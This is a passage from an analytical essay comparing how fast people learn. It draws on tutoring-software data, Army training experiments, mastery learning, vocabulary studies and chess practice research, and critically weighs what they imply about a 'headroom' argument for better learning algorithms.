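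The lesson raised Ann's score by 1.95 and Ben's by 1.05. Ann learned almost twice as much from it and needed about ten fewer exercises afterwards, but the model gives them the same learning rate. Skycak says the method assumes that students learn nothing from the lesson. More precisely, the model correctly describes their progress during practice, but it would be a mistake to treat Ann's 75 percent as knowledge she had before the lesson. A full measure of learning rate would also include what people gain from instruction, which the slope leaves out.

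One reader of *The myth of the quick learner*, The Hechinger Report's article about the study, made the same objection and suggested testing students before the lesson. The reader added that quick learners might learn something from the test itself. Koedinger and colleagues instead propose counting how often students practiced the relevant skills before the course and checking whether this accounts for their starting levels. If it did, differences in learning from the lesson could explain little of the variation in those levels.

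Skycak's own evidence is hard to interpret. He tutored one boy who did about 400 calculus problems over a year, plus a few practice exams, and got the top score of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam. Five pupils in his accelerated class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. But Skycak had already spent an hour most weekends for three years talking about mathematics with the boy, and nobody measured what the boy had learned from those conversations. Skycak had also singled him out as an extreme case.

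A correspondent suggested to Skycak that students may learn up to six times as much from practice questions as from a lesson's reading and videos, which would limit how much anyone could gain from the lesson. Skycak agreed that most learning comes from solving problems. He thinks the rare exceptions are already practicing while they read, because they invent examples and test them in their heads.

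Koedinger's comments are compatible with this view. He told The Hechinger Report that students probably learn at different rates with pencil and paper, without guided practice and feedback, because some are better at checking their work and seeking help. Lectures and assigned readings usually lack guided practice too. Students could therefore differ in how much they learn from a lesson and still progress at similar rates once they start using the software.

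### How large is the gap between fast and slow learners?

Skycak also thinks the title's "astonishing regularity" is an exaggeration. He calculates that students at the 75th percentile of learning rate improve 1.5 times as fast as those at the 25th when improvement is measured in percentage points, and twice as fast when it is measured in log odds. He repeats the log-odds estimate in *Learning Rate Differences Exist*.

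The first figure follows from the paper's gains of 2.56 and 1.70 percentage points per attempt. The second is harder to reproduce. The median slope was 0.09 and the middle half of students spanned 0.018, so the 25th and 75th percentiles should be at about 0.081 and 0.099, a ratio of 1.2. The numbers of attempts needed, 7.9 and 6.9, give a ratio of only 1.14. These results differ because they are based on medians across 27 datasets, and medians of related quantities need not be consistent with each other, but none of the results is close to 2.

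Skycak doesn't show how he got his figure. He could have reached it by assuming that the fast learners began at 75 percent and the slow ones at 55 percent. A gain of 2.56 percentage points from 75 percent is 0.14 in log odds, and a gain of 1.70 points from 55 percent is 0.07. But those starting levels are for students whom the team grouped by initial knowledge, while the gains are for students grouped by learning rate, so the fast learners didn't necessarily start high.

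His claim that the 75th percentile is nowhere near exceptional is better supported. If learning rates followed a bell curve with the paper's typical SD of 0.015, someone four SDs above the mean would gain 0.15 per attempt, or 1.7 times the average. This extrapolates far beyond anyone the study could have identified.

### How much practice enters the model

In 2026 another team refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets. They closely reproduced the original results, but found that the small spread in learning rates depends heavily on which attempts are included. The number of times each student practiced each skill varied enormously. In one online college course, students made more than ten attempts at a skill in only 16 percent of cases, but those cases supplied 80 percent of the data.

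For their first test, they kept only the first ten attempts in each sequence, which was possible in 20 datasets. The estimated SD of students' learning rates rose in 18 of them, with a median change of +118 percent. The SD of starting levels hardly changed (median −1.5 percent).

For the second, they analyzed sequences of up to ten attempts separately from longer ones. In all nine datasets with enough of both, learning rates varied more in the short sequences, typically by a factor of more than three. In a high school geometry course, the standard deviation was 0.103 in the short sequences and 0.014 in the long ones.

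Starting levels are stable because every sequence has a first attempt. The learning rate depends on how many attempts the student made, because it is the slope of a straight line through all of them, and people tend to improve quickly at first and then level off. For a student who learned fast at the beginning, a line through the first ten attempts can be steep, but a line through 300 will be nearly flat. If long sequences dominate the data, students may look alike because most of the line covers practice that no longer helped them much.

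The software can make this worse, because many tutoring programs stop setting exercises on a skill once the student has mastered it. A fast learner may stop after four attempts, while a slow learner makes fifteen. For a line fitted to n equally spaced and equally noisy points, the random variance of the slope is proportional to 12 ÷ (n(n² − 1)). The slope from four attempts therefore has 56 times the variance of the slope from fifteen, so the model's estimates of learning speed are least precise for the students who learned fastest.

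When information about a student is poor, the model relies more on the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and a simplified version of the rule is:

estimated difference = w × observed difference, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the SD of true learning rates across students, and s is the typical random error in one student's slope. Suppose τ is 0.03 and a student's answers suggest a learning rate 0.10 above average. If s is 0.06, w is 0.2 and the model's estimate is only 0.02 above average. With enough data to reduce s to 0.02, w would be about 0.7 and the estimate would be 0.07 above average.

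Shrinkage is a sensible way to estimate an individual's learning rate, since extreme results are partly luck. But the resulting estimates vary less than the true rates, and Koedinger and colleagues used the spread of these estimates as their main measure. The narrowing was severe in one algebra dataset, where the median student made only seven attempts, and negligible in a language course where the median was 1,787. This shrinkage can't explain the 118 percent increase, however, because the 2026 team compared the model's direct estimates of τ.

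The larger estimates are not necessarily more accurate. A student with a lucky run of correct answers may be released early and look like a fast learner, and the short sequences also include students who gave up. The 2026 team did not determine which of these effects mattered most, and they regard the true spread as an open question. The MATHia replication has the same weakness as the original because it used the same model on the same kind of data. Simpson and colleagues expected learning rates to vary more in a part of MATHia that gives every student the same number of exercises, but they had not yet tested this.

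In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) studied software that does not end practice early for fast learners. The Campus AI app generates exercises from students' own study materials and chooses among them largely at random, with little regard to performance. Among 7,161 students, those at the 25th percentile of starting level needed 12.2 attempts to reach 80 percent, while those at the 75th needed 2.8. Students at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed 8.3 attempts and those at the 75th needed 7.0, almost exactly as in the original study.

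This is some evidence that early release did not produce the regularity, but the app's users could still skip exercises or stop at any time. Beauchesne and colleagues, who work for the company, dropped any skill with fewer than five attempts, which could have removed skills that students learned quickly and then abandoned. The typical student practiced only three of the remaining skills, so shrinkage may have been strong. Most skills also appeared in only one student's data, which makes it hard to tell a fast learner from a student with easy material.

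### Consequences for the headroom argument

If learning rates are nearly equal, the large gaps between ordinary students come mostly from earlier experience and are not evidence that some brains have better learning algorithms. The finding would support Barnett's original claim about equal learning rates, but it would not show that the human rate is close to the best possible, since everyone could share the same mediocre algorithm.

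The refitted data allow for larger differences. With only the first ten attempts, the median average gain was 0.126 per attempt. Increasing the 2026 team's median SD estimate from the full data by 118 percent gives an SD of about 0.055. With that SD, students at the 75th percentile would learn 1.8 times as fast as those at the 25th, and someone four SDs above the mean would learn 2.7 times as fast as the average student. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different sets of courses and assume a bell curve. Still, they suggest that even with these larger differences, very rare people learn about 3 times as fast as average. Attention, memory or better preparation could explain this as easily as a better algorithm.

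Studies of tutoring software may also miss the abilities that make some people exceptional learners. The software breaks a subject into small steps, points out mistakes and supplies explanations, which a student working alone would have to do without it. Skycak compares this to feeding people with a small spoon, so that everyone takes similar bites whatever the size of their mouths. If good learners are mainly better at finding the right next step and noticing their own errors, software that does both for everyone would make learning rates look more equal. Those habits might be quite easy to copy, in people or in machines.

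These datasets don't measure discovery, because no student had to find a result that the teacher didn't already know. The model also counts attempts but not the time they take, so two students with the same slope could need very different amounts of time to master a skill.

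## Time needed to learn in military training, schools and the laboratory

Another way to measure learning rate is to give everyone the same teaching, set a standard of performance, and record how many minutes or attempts each person needs to reach it. Dividing one person's time by another's gives a true ratio, which IQ scores cannot provide. These studies have found much larger differences than those seen with the tutoring software, although most of the largest ratios compare slow learners with fast ones, rather than ordinary learners with exceptional ones.

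### Army recruits in 1967

In October 1966 the US Department of Defense lowered its entry standard to the legal minimum, the tenth percentile on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). This written test covered verbal ability, arithmetic, spatial patterns and familiarity with tools. The Army expected recruits with marginal scores to make up about a quarter of its intake and needed to know how to train them.

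*Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges* (Fox, Taylor and Caylor, 1969) reported experiments on 183 new recruits at Fort Ord, California. The high-aptitude group (72 men) had scored between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the middle group (30) between the 45th and 55th, and the low group (81) between the 10th and 21st. Each man learned alone with an instructor, who answered questions, gave hints and corrected mistakes immediately. The researchers designed the lessons to suit the low scorers, with simple language, many pictures and small steps, and ignored the cost.

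Each man attempted only some of the eight tasks. Two mainly tested reactions, such as pressing the right one of four levers when a red light came on. High scorers took about 0.7 seconds to do this and low scorers about 0.8. The other six required the men to learn something.

| Task | Standard | Low scorers' time or attempts, relative to high scorers' | Middle scorers' time or attempts, relative to high scorers' |
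|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a rifle | Under 70 seconds | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| Disassembling a rifle | Under 50 seconds | About 2 | Not tested |
| Preparing a missile for launch in 34 steps | Fewer than five hints | At least 4 (time) | 1.6 (time) |
| Learning 26 map symbols | All correct | About 4 | About 2 |
| Learning the 26-word phonetic alphabet | All correct | About 2 | No clear difference |
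| Plotting aircraft from range and bearing | 9 out of 10 correct | 4 | 1.3 |

Some of the ratios for low scorers are too small because the researchers treated men who never reached the standard as if they had succeeded on their last permitted attempt. This applied to five of the 21 low scorers on the missile task and six of the 24 on the plotting task. The low scorers also varied a great deal. Almost half had learned the map symbols by the fifth attempt, while about a fifth still hadn't after twelve.

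The last column matters more for the headroom argument because it compares good learners with ordinary ones. Middle scorers were usually much closer to the high scorers than to the low scorers. If most of a fourfold gap between the bottom and the top lies below the middle, the gap is a poor measure of how far an ordinary brain falls short of a good one.

Fox and colleagues also describe a 1959 study of tank training with larger ratios. In most skill areas, high-aptitude trainees who received half the standard training did at least as well as medium-aptitude trainees who received double and low-aptitude trainees who received triple, which gives ratios of 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. However, the study compared test scores after fixed periods and did not measure how long each man took to reach a standard. If extra training adds little after the first few weeks, a trainee who is slightly behind may need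 a very long time to catch up, or may never catch up. The low-aptitude group remained poor at gunnery even with triple the training, so a ratio of times has no clear meaning there.

### Carroll's model and Bloom's claim

In 1963 the American psychologist John Carroll proposed a model of school learning that treats aptitude as a matter of time:

degree of learning = f(time spent ÷ time needed)

The time a student needs to learn something depends on his aptitude and the quality of the teaching, while the time he spends depends on how much the school allows and how long he is willing to persist. Suppose one student needs two hours to learn a topic, another needs ten, and the class spends five hours on it. The first student masters the topic, while the second runs out of time and does badly on the test. If each student had as long as he needed, their test scores would be similar, but the second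 would have spent five times as long. *Time & Learning Theory* describes a 1985 experiment by Maribeth Gettinger in which fourth and fifth graders who spent less time than they needed learned less, and remembered less a week later.

Benjamin Bloom, whose phrase "favorable learning conditions" Koedinger's team borrowed, thought that the time students need could change. Bloom (1978) estimated that some students take about five times as long as others over the first task in a series. He recommended mastery learning, in which teachers test students after each short unit and give extra help to those who have not mastered it. After several units, he wrote, the difference between fast and slow learners becomes hard to detect without very exact timing. He concluded that "What any person in the world can learn, almost all persons can learn", given the right conditions.

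This could happen if students are slow mainly because they lack earlier material. A student who never understood fractions will struggle with every later topic that uses them, so extra help at the start would save time in all of those topics. But Bloom limited his claim to the middle 95 percent of students, excluding 2 or 3 percent with emotional or physical difficulties and another 1 or 2 percent who learn in "unusually capable ways". So even if he was right, his theory leaves out the people the headroom argument depends on.

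Later tests have had mixed results on whether the gap shrinks. *Can Group Instruction Facilitate Personalized Education?* (Rouhani, 2017) reviews several of them. Marshall Arlin followed mastery classes through ten units in 1984 and concluded that slower students needed just as much extra time at the end as at the beginning. Thomas Guskey and Therese Pigott later looked at Arlin's figures and found a significant decrease, as students needed only a quarter as much remedial time in unit 9 as in unit 2. Three studies from the 1970s also found that the differences shrank. Two from the 1990s did not, though one allowed students only two rounds of extra help per unit.

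Remedial time is also an incomplete measure of learning rate, because classes that make fast students wait don't measure how quickly those students could have learned. Suppose a lesson lasts 60 minutes, and a slow student needs 60 more minutes in an early unit but only 15 more in a late one. Compared with a student who needs no extra help, the slow student's total time seems to fall from 2 times as long to 1.25 times. But if the faster student could have learned each lesson in 20 minutes, the ratio of the times they needed fell from 6 to 3.75.

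Guskey and Pigott also found that mastery classes did 0.58 SD better than ordinary classes on tests of the course material but only 0.04 SD better on standardized tests. This is a reason to doubt that mastery learning made students better learners in general. It may only have ensured that more of them learned the course.

### Learning word pairs

Laboratory researchers can choose material that almost nobody knows. In *Learning Efficiency*, Zerr, Berg and colleagues (2018) asked adults to learn 45 Lithuanian words and their English translations. They saw each pair once for four seconds and then tried to type the translations. They saw the correct answer after each attempt, and the program removed each word from later rounds once they got it right. The researchers counted how many rounds each person needed to get all 45 right once, then showed everyone the full list again and gave a final memory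 test.

In an online group of 281 people, the number of rounds ranged from 2 to 16, with a median of 8. The fastest quarter needed 6 or fewer and the slowest quarter 10 or more. The researchers left out 46 people who had not finished after 16 rounds, so these figures omit some of the slowest learners. They also left out 108 who admitted writing words down. Others may have cheated without admitting it, so the fastest scores are doubtful.

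A second group of 92 people learned the words in a brain scanner, where cheating was much harder. They needed between 4 and 22 rounds, with a median of 9. The slowest person took 5.5 times as many rounds as the fastest, but the median person took only 2.25 times as many. The differences in time were probably smaller, because later rounds contained fewer words.

Fast learners also remembered more, even though they had practiced less. The correlation between the number of rounds and the final score was between −0.46 and −0.71, depending on the group and the delay, which ranged from five minutes to about two and a half days. McDermott and Zerr point out in *Individual Differences in Learning Efficiency* that this appears to conflict with earlier research, which repeatedly found that conditions that slow learning tend to improve memory. A method that slows everyone down may still help people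 remember, even though the slower learners among them remember less.

Fast learners don't always remember better. *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, a 2025 case study, followed a man with amnesia since childhood, who needed many more repetitions than his younger sister to learn 12 abbreviations. Nine weeks later he remembered all of them, while she had forgotten one. In *When Learning Disturbs Memory* (2018), a study of Japanese vocabulary, later learning disrupted fast learners' memories more than slow learners', perhaps because the slow learners had seen the words more often.

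The differences in speed were fairly stable in Zerr's study. People ranked similarly when they learned a new list about 30 hours later (r = 0.68), as did 46 people who returned after roughly three years (r = 0.70). Temporary factors such as a bad night's sleep or lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of these lasting differences.

Learning speed was moderately related to general ability. Among the 92 people in the second group, the number of rounds correlated −0.46 with IQ, −0.48 with the speed of simple mental operations and −0.46 with scores on a standard memory test. Intelligence, mental speed and memory together accounted for only a third of the variance in an overall score for learning and retention.

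### From ratios to orders of magnitude

A ratio's size in orders of magnitude is its base-10 logarithm, so 2 to 1 is 0.3 orders of magnitude, 4 to 1 is 0.6 and 5 to 1 is 0.7. The Army's gaps between low and high scorers range from 0.3 to a little over 0.6 orders of magnitude, Bloom's starting gap is 0.7, and the gap between the slowest and fastest people in the scanner is 0.74.

The gaps between ordinary and fast learners are smaller. Middle scorers in the Army tasks were mostly 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude slower than high scorers, and the median person in the scanner was 0.35 orders of magnitude slower than the fastest. The middle half of the scanner group needed 7 to 11 rounds, a ratio of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. In Koedinger's study of tutoring software, the comparable ratio was 1.5 measured in percentage points. In log odds, the study's median learning rates imply a ratio of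 about 1.2, though Skycak puts it at 2.

None of these studies included enough people to find someone four SDs above the mean, but they allow rough extrapolations. For the word pairs, a straight line through the scanner group's results gives:

expected rounds = 9.3 − 0.46 × 3.6 × (IQ − 115.5) ÷ 14

Here 9.3 and 3.6 are the mean and SD of the number of rounds, and 115.5 and 14 are the mean and SD of the group's IQ scores. Someone with an IQ of 100 would need 11.1 rounds and someone with an IQ of 160 would need 4.0, so the person with the higher IQ would learn 2.8 times as fast.

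In the Army data, the high-aptitude group averaged about 1.75 SDs above the mean, if aptitude follows a bell curve. If each additional SD multiplies speed by the same factor, a person four SDs above the mean would be about 1.8 times as fast as average at plotting aircraft, 3 times as fast at the missile task and 5 times as fast at map symbols. These figures are close to the factor of about 3 from the larger estimates for tutoring software. However, they describe people chosen for high test scores, and the fastest learner in 32,000 would do better.

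### Prior knowledge, motivation and attention

When several separate causes make one person learn faster than another, their effects multiply. If one recruit learns four times as fast as another, and better reading and arithmetic alone account for a factor of 2, everything else accounts for only another factor of 2. Nobody has divided up the measured ratios in this way, but the studies contain some clues.

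Prior knowledge probably matters most in school. Bloom thought it accounted for a quarter to a half of the variation in achievement, but he used aptitude test scores as a proxy, so his estimate cannot separate knowledge from ability. In the Army study, the groups did not differ significantly on pretests of the map symbols and the phonetic alphabet, and none of the men had used that type of rifle. But they differed enormously in more general knowledge. Among those tested, 94 percent of the high scorers and none of the low scorers read at twelfth-grade level or above, and 55 percent of the low scorers got every division problem wrong. A man who already understands degrees and distances has much less to learn about plotting aircraft.

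The missile task came with a written checklist, which must have helped good readers more. When the instructors took it away, the high scorers needed about 10 more hints than before, while the low scorers who had reached the standard needed only about 7 more. Fox and colleagues thought the low scorers had relied on memorizing the steps. The low scorers may therefore have spent some of their extra time learning things the original standard did not measure.

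Prior knowledge cannot explain much of the difference in learning Lithuanian words, though practice at memorizing might. Zerr and colleagues found no link between performance and how often people reported using particular strategies, but did not measure how well people used them. *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* (2025) studied one such skill, the ability to find unusual links between ideas, in 142 people. It used the same kind of word-learning task and controlled for intelligence. Someone who quickly thinks of a link between a foreign word and its translation may need fewer repetitions, and other people could perhaps learn to do the same.

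Differences in motivation seem to have had little effect on these short tasks. In Zerr's study, self-reported effort was unrelated to performance, though people may be poor judges of how hard they try compared with others. Interest was weakly related to performance on the first day (r = 0.18) and not reliably related on the second. In the Army, company commanders' weekly ratings of the men's soldierly qualities were also unrelated to AFQT scores, which makes it less likely that low scorers were simply unwilling. Motivation could matter much more over years of study.

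Attention may explain more. An earlier report on most of the people in the scanner group found that good learners showed a larger drop in activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas that are usually less active when a person attends to the outside world. Zerr and colleagues consider control of attention a likely cause of efficient learning, but they leave open whether any "raw learning difference" would remain after accounting for attention, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) and strategy.

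For at least one kind of learning, people may not differ reliably in speed. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments on implicit learning, in which people improve at a sequence of movements without trying to memorize it. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently faster than anyone else, although the same people differed reliably in working memory and mental speed. If the brain's basic rule for changing its connections works about equally well in everyone, then fast learners learn faster because that rule gets better input, for example through steadier attention or better-organized information. The finding may apply only to movement sequences, and the researchers note that they may have missed rare cases of unusual talent.

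Forgetting may be different. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025) linked how fast 33 students forgot Swahili words to brain scans taken 6 to 12 months earlier, and attributed the forgetting to memory decay rather than trouble with retrieval. Age also affects learning speed. In *Accelerated forgetting in healthy older samples*, 30 older adults needed an average of 70 trials to learn material that 30 younger adults learned in 49, although the groups had the same average estimated IQ. The older adults needed 1.4 times as many trials, a gap nearly as large as some of those between middle and high scorers in the Army, and aging is unlikely to give the brain a worse algorithm.

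### Do complex tasks widen the gap?

The Army ratios seem to grow with the complexity of the task, from about 1.2 for pressing levers to 2 for rifles and at least 4 for plotting aircraft. The phonetic alphabet doesn't fit, perhaps because each word begins with the letter it stands for. Fox and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect low scorers to have more trouble as complexity rises, but said they could not test this with their data, because they had no numerical scale of complexity and some tasks were hard for other reasons, such as the missile procedure, which was simple but long.

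The length of a procedure alone can turn a small difference in accuracy per step into a large difference in the number of attempts needed to complete it without error. Suppose one person gets each step right 95 percent of the time and another 85 percent, and neither improves with practice. If p is the chance of getting one step right, a perfect run of n steps takes an average of 1 ÷ pⁿ attempts.

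One step: 1.05 attempts against 1.18, a ratio of 1.1

Ten steps: 1.7 attempts against 5.1, a ratio of 3

This supports the idea that small improvements in a brain can bring large gains, but the gains soon reach a limit. Even a person who never made a mistake would need one attempt, so the faster person in the example could improve by a factor of only 1.7. The Army's plotting task also left almost no room to do better than the high scorers, three-quarters of whom reached the standard after a single lesson.

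## Practice and talent among chess players and other experts

The tasks in the Army and laboratory studies took minutes or days to learn, whereas people need years to become concert violinists or chess masters. Many psychologists think practice matters far more over those years than differences in how fast people learn. If so, most geniuses learn at an ordinary speed but have had an unusual amount of good training, and their achievements are little evidence of how much learning algorithms could be improved.

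### The case for practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson made this argument in 1993 with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. They asked violin students at a Berlin music academy to estimate how much they had practiced alone in each year of their lives. By age 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours in total, compared with 5,300 for other good students and 3,400 for those training as music teachers. By age 20, the top group had averaged 10,000 hours. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* explains that Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) later popularized this as a rule that 10,000 hours of deliberate practice bring mastery.

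Ericsson's team did not propose that rule, but they did claim that people reach different levels of skill largely because they have practiced different amounts. They meant demanding practice, in which the learner works on tasks designed to correct particular weaknesses, gets feedback, and can keep up the effort for only a few hours a day. The team accepted that people inherit different levels of motivation and energy, but not that they inherit different cognitive talents. Ericsson had already helped to train average students to remember longer strings of digits than people with supposedly inborn gifts could.

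This would explain why experts are rare even if their brains are ordinary, because few people have both the family support and the persistence for a decade of such work. Chess players' histories fit the basic pattern, since higher-ranked players have practised more on average. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* gives average practice totals of 11,715 hours for players with an international rating but no title, 19,618 for FIDE masters (the lowest of three titles in the survey) and 27,929 for international masters, the next title up.

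### Hours needed to become a chess master

Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) explain that researchers in Ericsson's tradition prefer objective tests of performance to credentials or reputation. Chess suits them because the Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent against them.

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The players estimated their weekly hours of practice for each year of their careers. Old rating lists showed when 34 of them had reached master level (2200 points), so the researchers could add up the hours each had needed to get there.

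| Practice before reaching master level | Fewest hours | Average | Most hours | Ratio of most to fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying alone | 728 | 4,325 | 16,120 | 22 |
| Studying or playing with others | 1,612 | 6,727 | 14,196 | 9 |
| Total | 3,016 | 11,053 | 23,608 | 8 |

Other players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. In a later review, *Deliberate practice*, Campitelli and Gobet put the minimum for becoming a master at about 3,000 hours and concluded that practice is necessary but not sufficient.

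The ratio of 8 compares the two extremes. The average master needed 3.7 times as many hours as the fastest, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. People also misremember how much they practiced. According to Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021), in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, estimates of lifetime practice typically have a reliability of about 0.75, which means that a quarter of their variance is error. If this applies to the masters' hours on a logarithmic scale, the ratio without the error would be roughly:

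7.8^√0.75 ≈ 6

However, the calculation leaves out everyone who never became a master, and some of them may be the slowest learners of all.

Better teaching could explain much of what remains. Gobet and Campitelli found that two variables predicted ratings best:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

According to this equation, ten times as much practice with others adds 243 points, and having a coach adds 168. A player without a coach would therefore need 10^(168 ÷ 243), or about 5, times as many hours with others to match a player who had one. A factor of 5 would account for most of the gap between the fastest and slowest masters, but the margin of error is wide, and coaches may choose promising pupils. The equation explains only 36 percent of the variance in ratings.

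About one in four players who became serious about chess by age 12 also reached international or grandmaster level, compared with one in 55 of those who became serious later. The link between starting age and rating remained after the researchers adjusted for total practice. They suggest that young brains may be more adaptable, or that children notice different patterns from adults. If so, the same person could learn chess faster at 8 than at 20. That difference would come from development and need not involve a better learning algorithm than other people have. Another possible explanation is that talented children take up the game seriously sooner.

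Some grandmasters have progressed very quickly. Magnus Carlsen entered his first tournament at eight and a half and became a grandmaster at 13, less than five years later. Gobet and Campitelli quote him as saying that he hardly played until he was eight, although Barnett thought he had played for hours a day since he was five. Hours of practice alone seem unlikely to explain such fast progress.

A study that followed 90 players through their careers provides more direct evidence on learning rate. According to Hess in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, more intelligent players gained more skill from the same amount of practice. This contradicts the view that cognitive ability matters only through how much people practice, though it does not show why the more intelligent players gained more.

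### How much of the variation does practice explain?

In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled studies from many fields and found that practice explained 14 percent of the variance in performance, or 19 percent after correction for measurement error. Before correction, it explained about a quarter of the variance in games and about a fifth in music and sports, but only 4 or 5 percent in education and 1 percent or less in professions. Practice mattered more in more predictable activities. An earlier analysis by Hambrick's group, also corrected for measurement error, put the share at 34 percent in chess and 30 percent in music.

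The variance that practice doesn't explain includes teaching quality, starting age, luck and any remaining error as well as talent, so it is not a measure of talent. The share that practice explains also depends on who is in the sample. If everyone had practiced for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, however much it had helped.

Ericsson replied that many of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. In one, students had reported only how many hours a week they spent on self-study. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell included only practice tailored to the individual, with or without a coach. The share of variance that practice explained rose to 29 percent, or 61 percent after correction for error.

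The correction accounts for more of that increase than the stricter definition does. The standard formula is:

corrected share = observed share ÷ (reliability of practice estimates × reliability of performance scores)

Hambrick's group assumed a reliability of 0.80 for the practice estimates. If the performance scores are perfectly reliable, correcting for measurement error with that value raises 29 percent to 36 percent. To reach 61 percent, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.48, which would mean that measurement error reduced the observed share to about half the true one. Another reanalysis, in 2020, produced an estimate only slightly above Macnamara's, although Debatin and colleagues object that it still counted simple study hours.

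Another difficulty is that Ericsson defined deliberate practice as the activities that researchers have found most effective for improving performance. If people judge an activity effective only after seeing who improved, it is not surprising that the best performers did more of it. A fair test would have to classify the activities before looking at the results.

Debatin and colleagues tried to measure the quality of practice separately from its quantity. They asked 178 tournament players how much they practiced with the aim of improving, and whether their training was good and suited to them. Among players who rated their training highly, practice was more than three times as strongly related to rating gains over the year as among players who rated theirs as average. But the researchers measured quality with a single question, and players who had improved may have rated their training more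 highly as a result.

*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) uses time-stamped records from 44,213 Chess.com users, so it doesn't rely on players' memories of how they practiced. Activities that resembled deliberate practice produced 3.61 times as much improvement per hour as playing games, yet players spent more than 90 percent of their time on games. The players chose their own activities, so the more ambitious may have done more exercises and also concentrated harder. But if the activities themselves caused most of the difference, an ordinary player could learn perhaps two or three times as fast with the same brain. That gain would be about as large as the roughly threefold advantage that earlier sections extrapolated for very rare learners.

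When a coach chooses the exercises, the player has better data. When players work out for themselves what to practice, it is less clear whether they have better data or a better learning algorithm, because diagnosing one's own weaknesses is part of how a person learns. Software could imitate that habit on the same hardware.

### The Polgár sisters

The best-known attempt to raise experts on purpose took place in Hungary, where László Polgár decided when his eldest daughter was very young that all his children would become great chess players. His daughter Susan became women's world champion. Judit, who started intensive practice at four, became a grandmaster at 15 and reached the world top ten. Sofia, the least successful of the three, still beat Viktor Korchnoi, once the second-best player in the world. A reader's comment under Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* treats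 the sisters' success as proof that such expertise does not come from genes.

Polgár's case is better evidence than most stories about prodigies, because he made his plan before anyone could know how his daughters would turn out. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for three prodigies to appear by chance in a family that had planned for them, so the training almost certainly mattered a great deal.

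Inheritance may still have been important. The girls got both their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, and there was no untrained sister to compare them with. They may have inherited an unusual ability to benefit from training, or the patience for it. Also, parents who tried something similar and failed don't become famous. The differences between the sisters don't settle the question, because sisters differ genetically and Judit, the youngest, grew up with two strong players to practice against. A better test would give the same training to many adopted children and see whether their results were related to the abilities of their biological parents.

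### Young stars and adult champions

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a 2025 review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Macnamara and Hambrick, complicates both the practice view and the popular picture of genius. It combines 19 datasets on 34,839 adults at the top of their fields, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, composers and chess players. In sport and chess, nearly 90 percent of the best young performers and the best adults were different people.

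The data on athletes illustrate how the team reached that figure. Of those who competed internationally as juniors, 18 percent later did so as adults. Of the adults who competed internationally, 28 percent had done so as juniors. Out of 100 international juniors, then, 18 would compete internationally as adults. Those 18 would make up 28 percent of the international adults, so there would be about 64 international adults in total.

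people in either group = 100 + 64 − 18 = 146

share in both groups = 18 ÷ 146 ≈ 12%

Early success still strongly predicts adult success. The odds of reaching international level as an adult were 49 times as high for international juniors as for other athletes in their sports. Most adult stars were never international juniors only because there are so many more of the other athletes.

Some of the review's percentages are less striking than they look. It reports that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of adult earners are 99 percent different people. But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the two would be 80 percent different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

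The differences among the very best are more surprising. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who ranked between fourth and tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower. The early work of future Nobel laureates had less impact than that of nominees who never won. World-class athletes had practiced their main sport less than national-class athletes had, the opposite of what Ericsson's theory predicts. They had spent more time on other sports, typically two of them over nine years.

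Critics think this pattern may come from how the people studied were chosen. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that the negative link is "the mechanical consequence of selection". A hypothetical example with 1,000 young athletes shows how this could happen.

| | Star as an adult | Not a star as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Star when young | 30 | 60 |
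| Not a star when young | 10 | 900 |

A third of the young stars become adult stars, compared with about 1 percent of the others. If only people who were stars at some age stay in the sport long enough for researchers to study them, the 900 who were never stars disappear from the data. Among those who remain, a third of the young stars and all ten of the others are adult stars, so early success seems to be a disadvantage.

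The link can reverse in this way only if early success itself helps people get into the sample. If researchers selected people on adult performance alone, and both early and adult performance followed bell curves, the link would shrink but remain positive. However, a former junior star who peaks at national level may well stay in the sport longer than an equally good late starter who never got a squad place.

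Güllich and colleagues considered two simpler statistical explanations: limited variation among the best performers and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme. They argued that neither would produce a negative link or make practice have opposite effects in juniors and adults. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues, using simulations and data from chess and athletics, that selection can weaken or reverse such predictors. It remains unclear how much of the reversal is real, but the finding that most adult champions were not top juniors doesn't depend on the answer.

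If slow starts and wide interests do help, the reason matters for the headroom argument. Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses. People who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, or they may avoid burnout and injury. Neither would require them to learn better than other people. The third is that varied experience teaches people how to learn, for example by showing them which methods work for them. An ordinary brain would then have acquired a better way of learning through experience, which would support the headroom argument more directly than an inborn gift would. Güllich and colleagues did not test these hypotheses in the review.

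### Motivation as a multiplier

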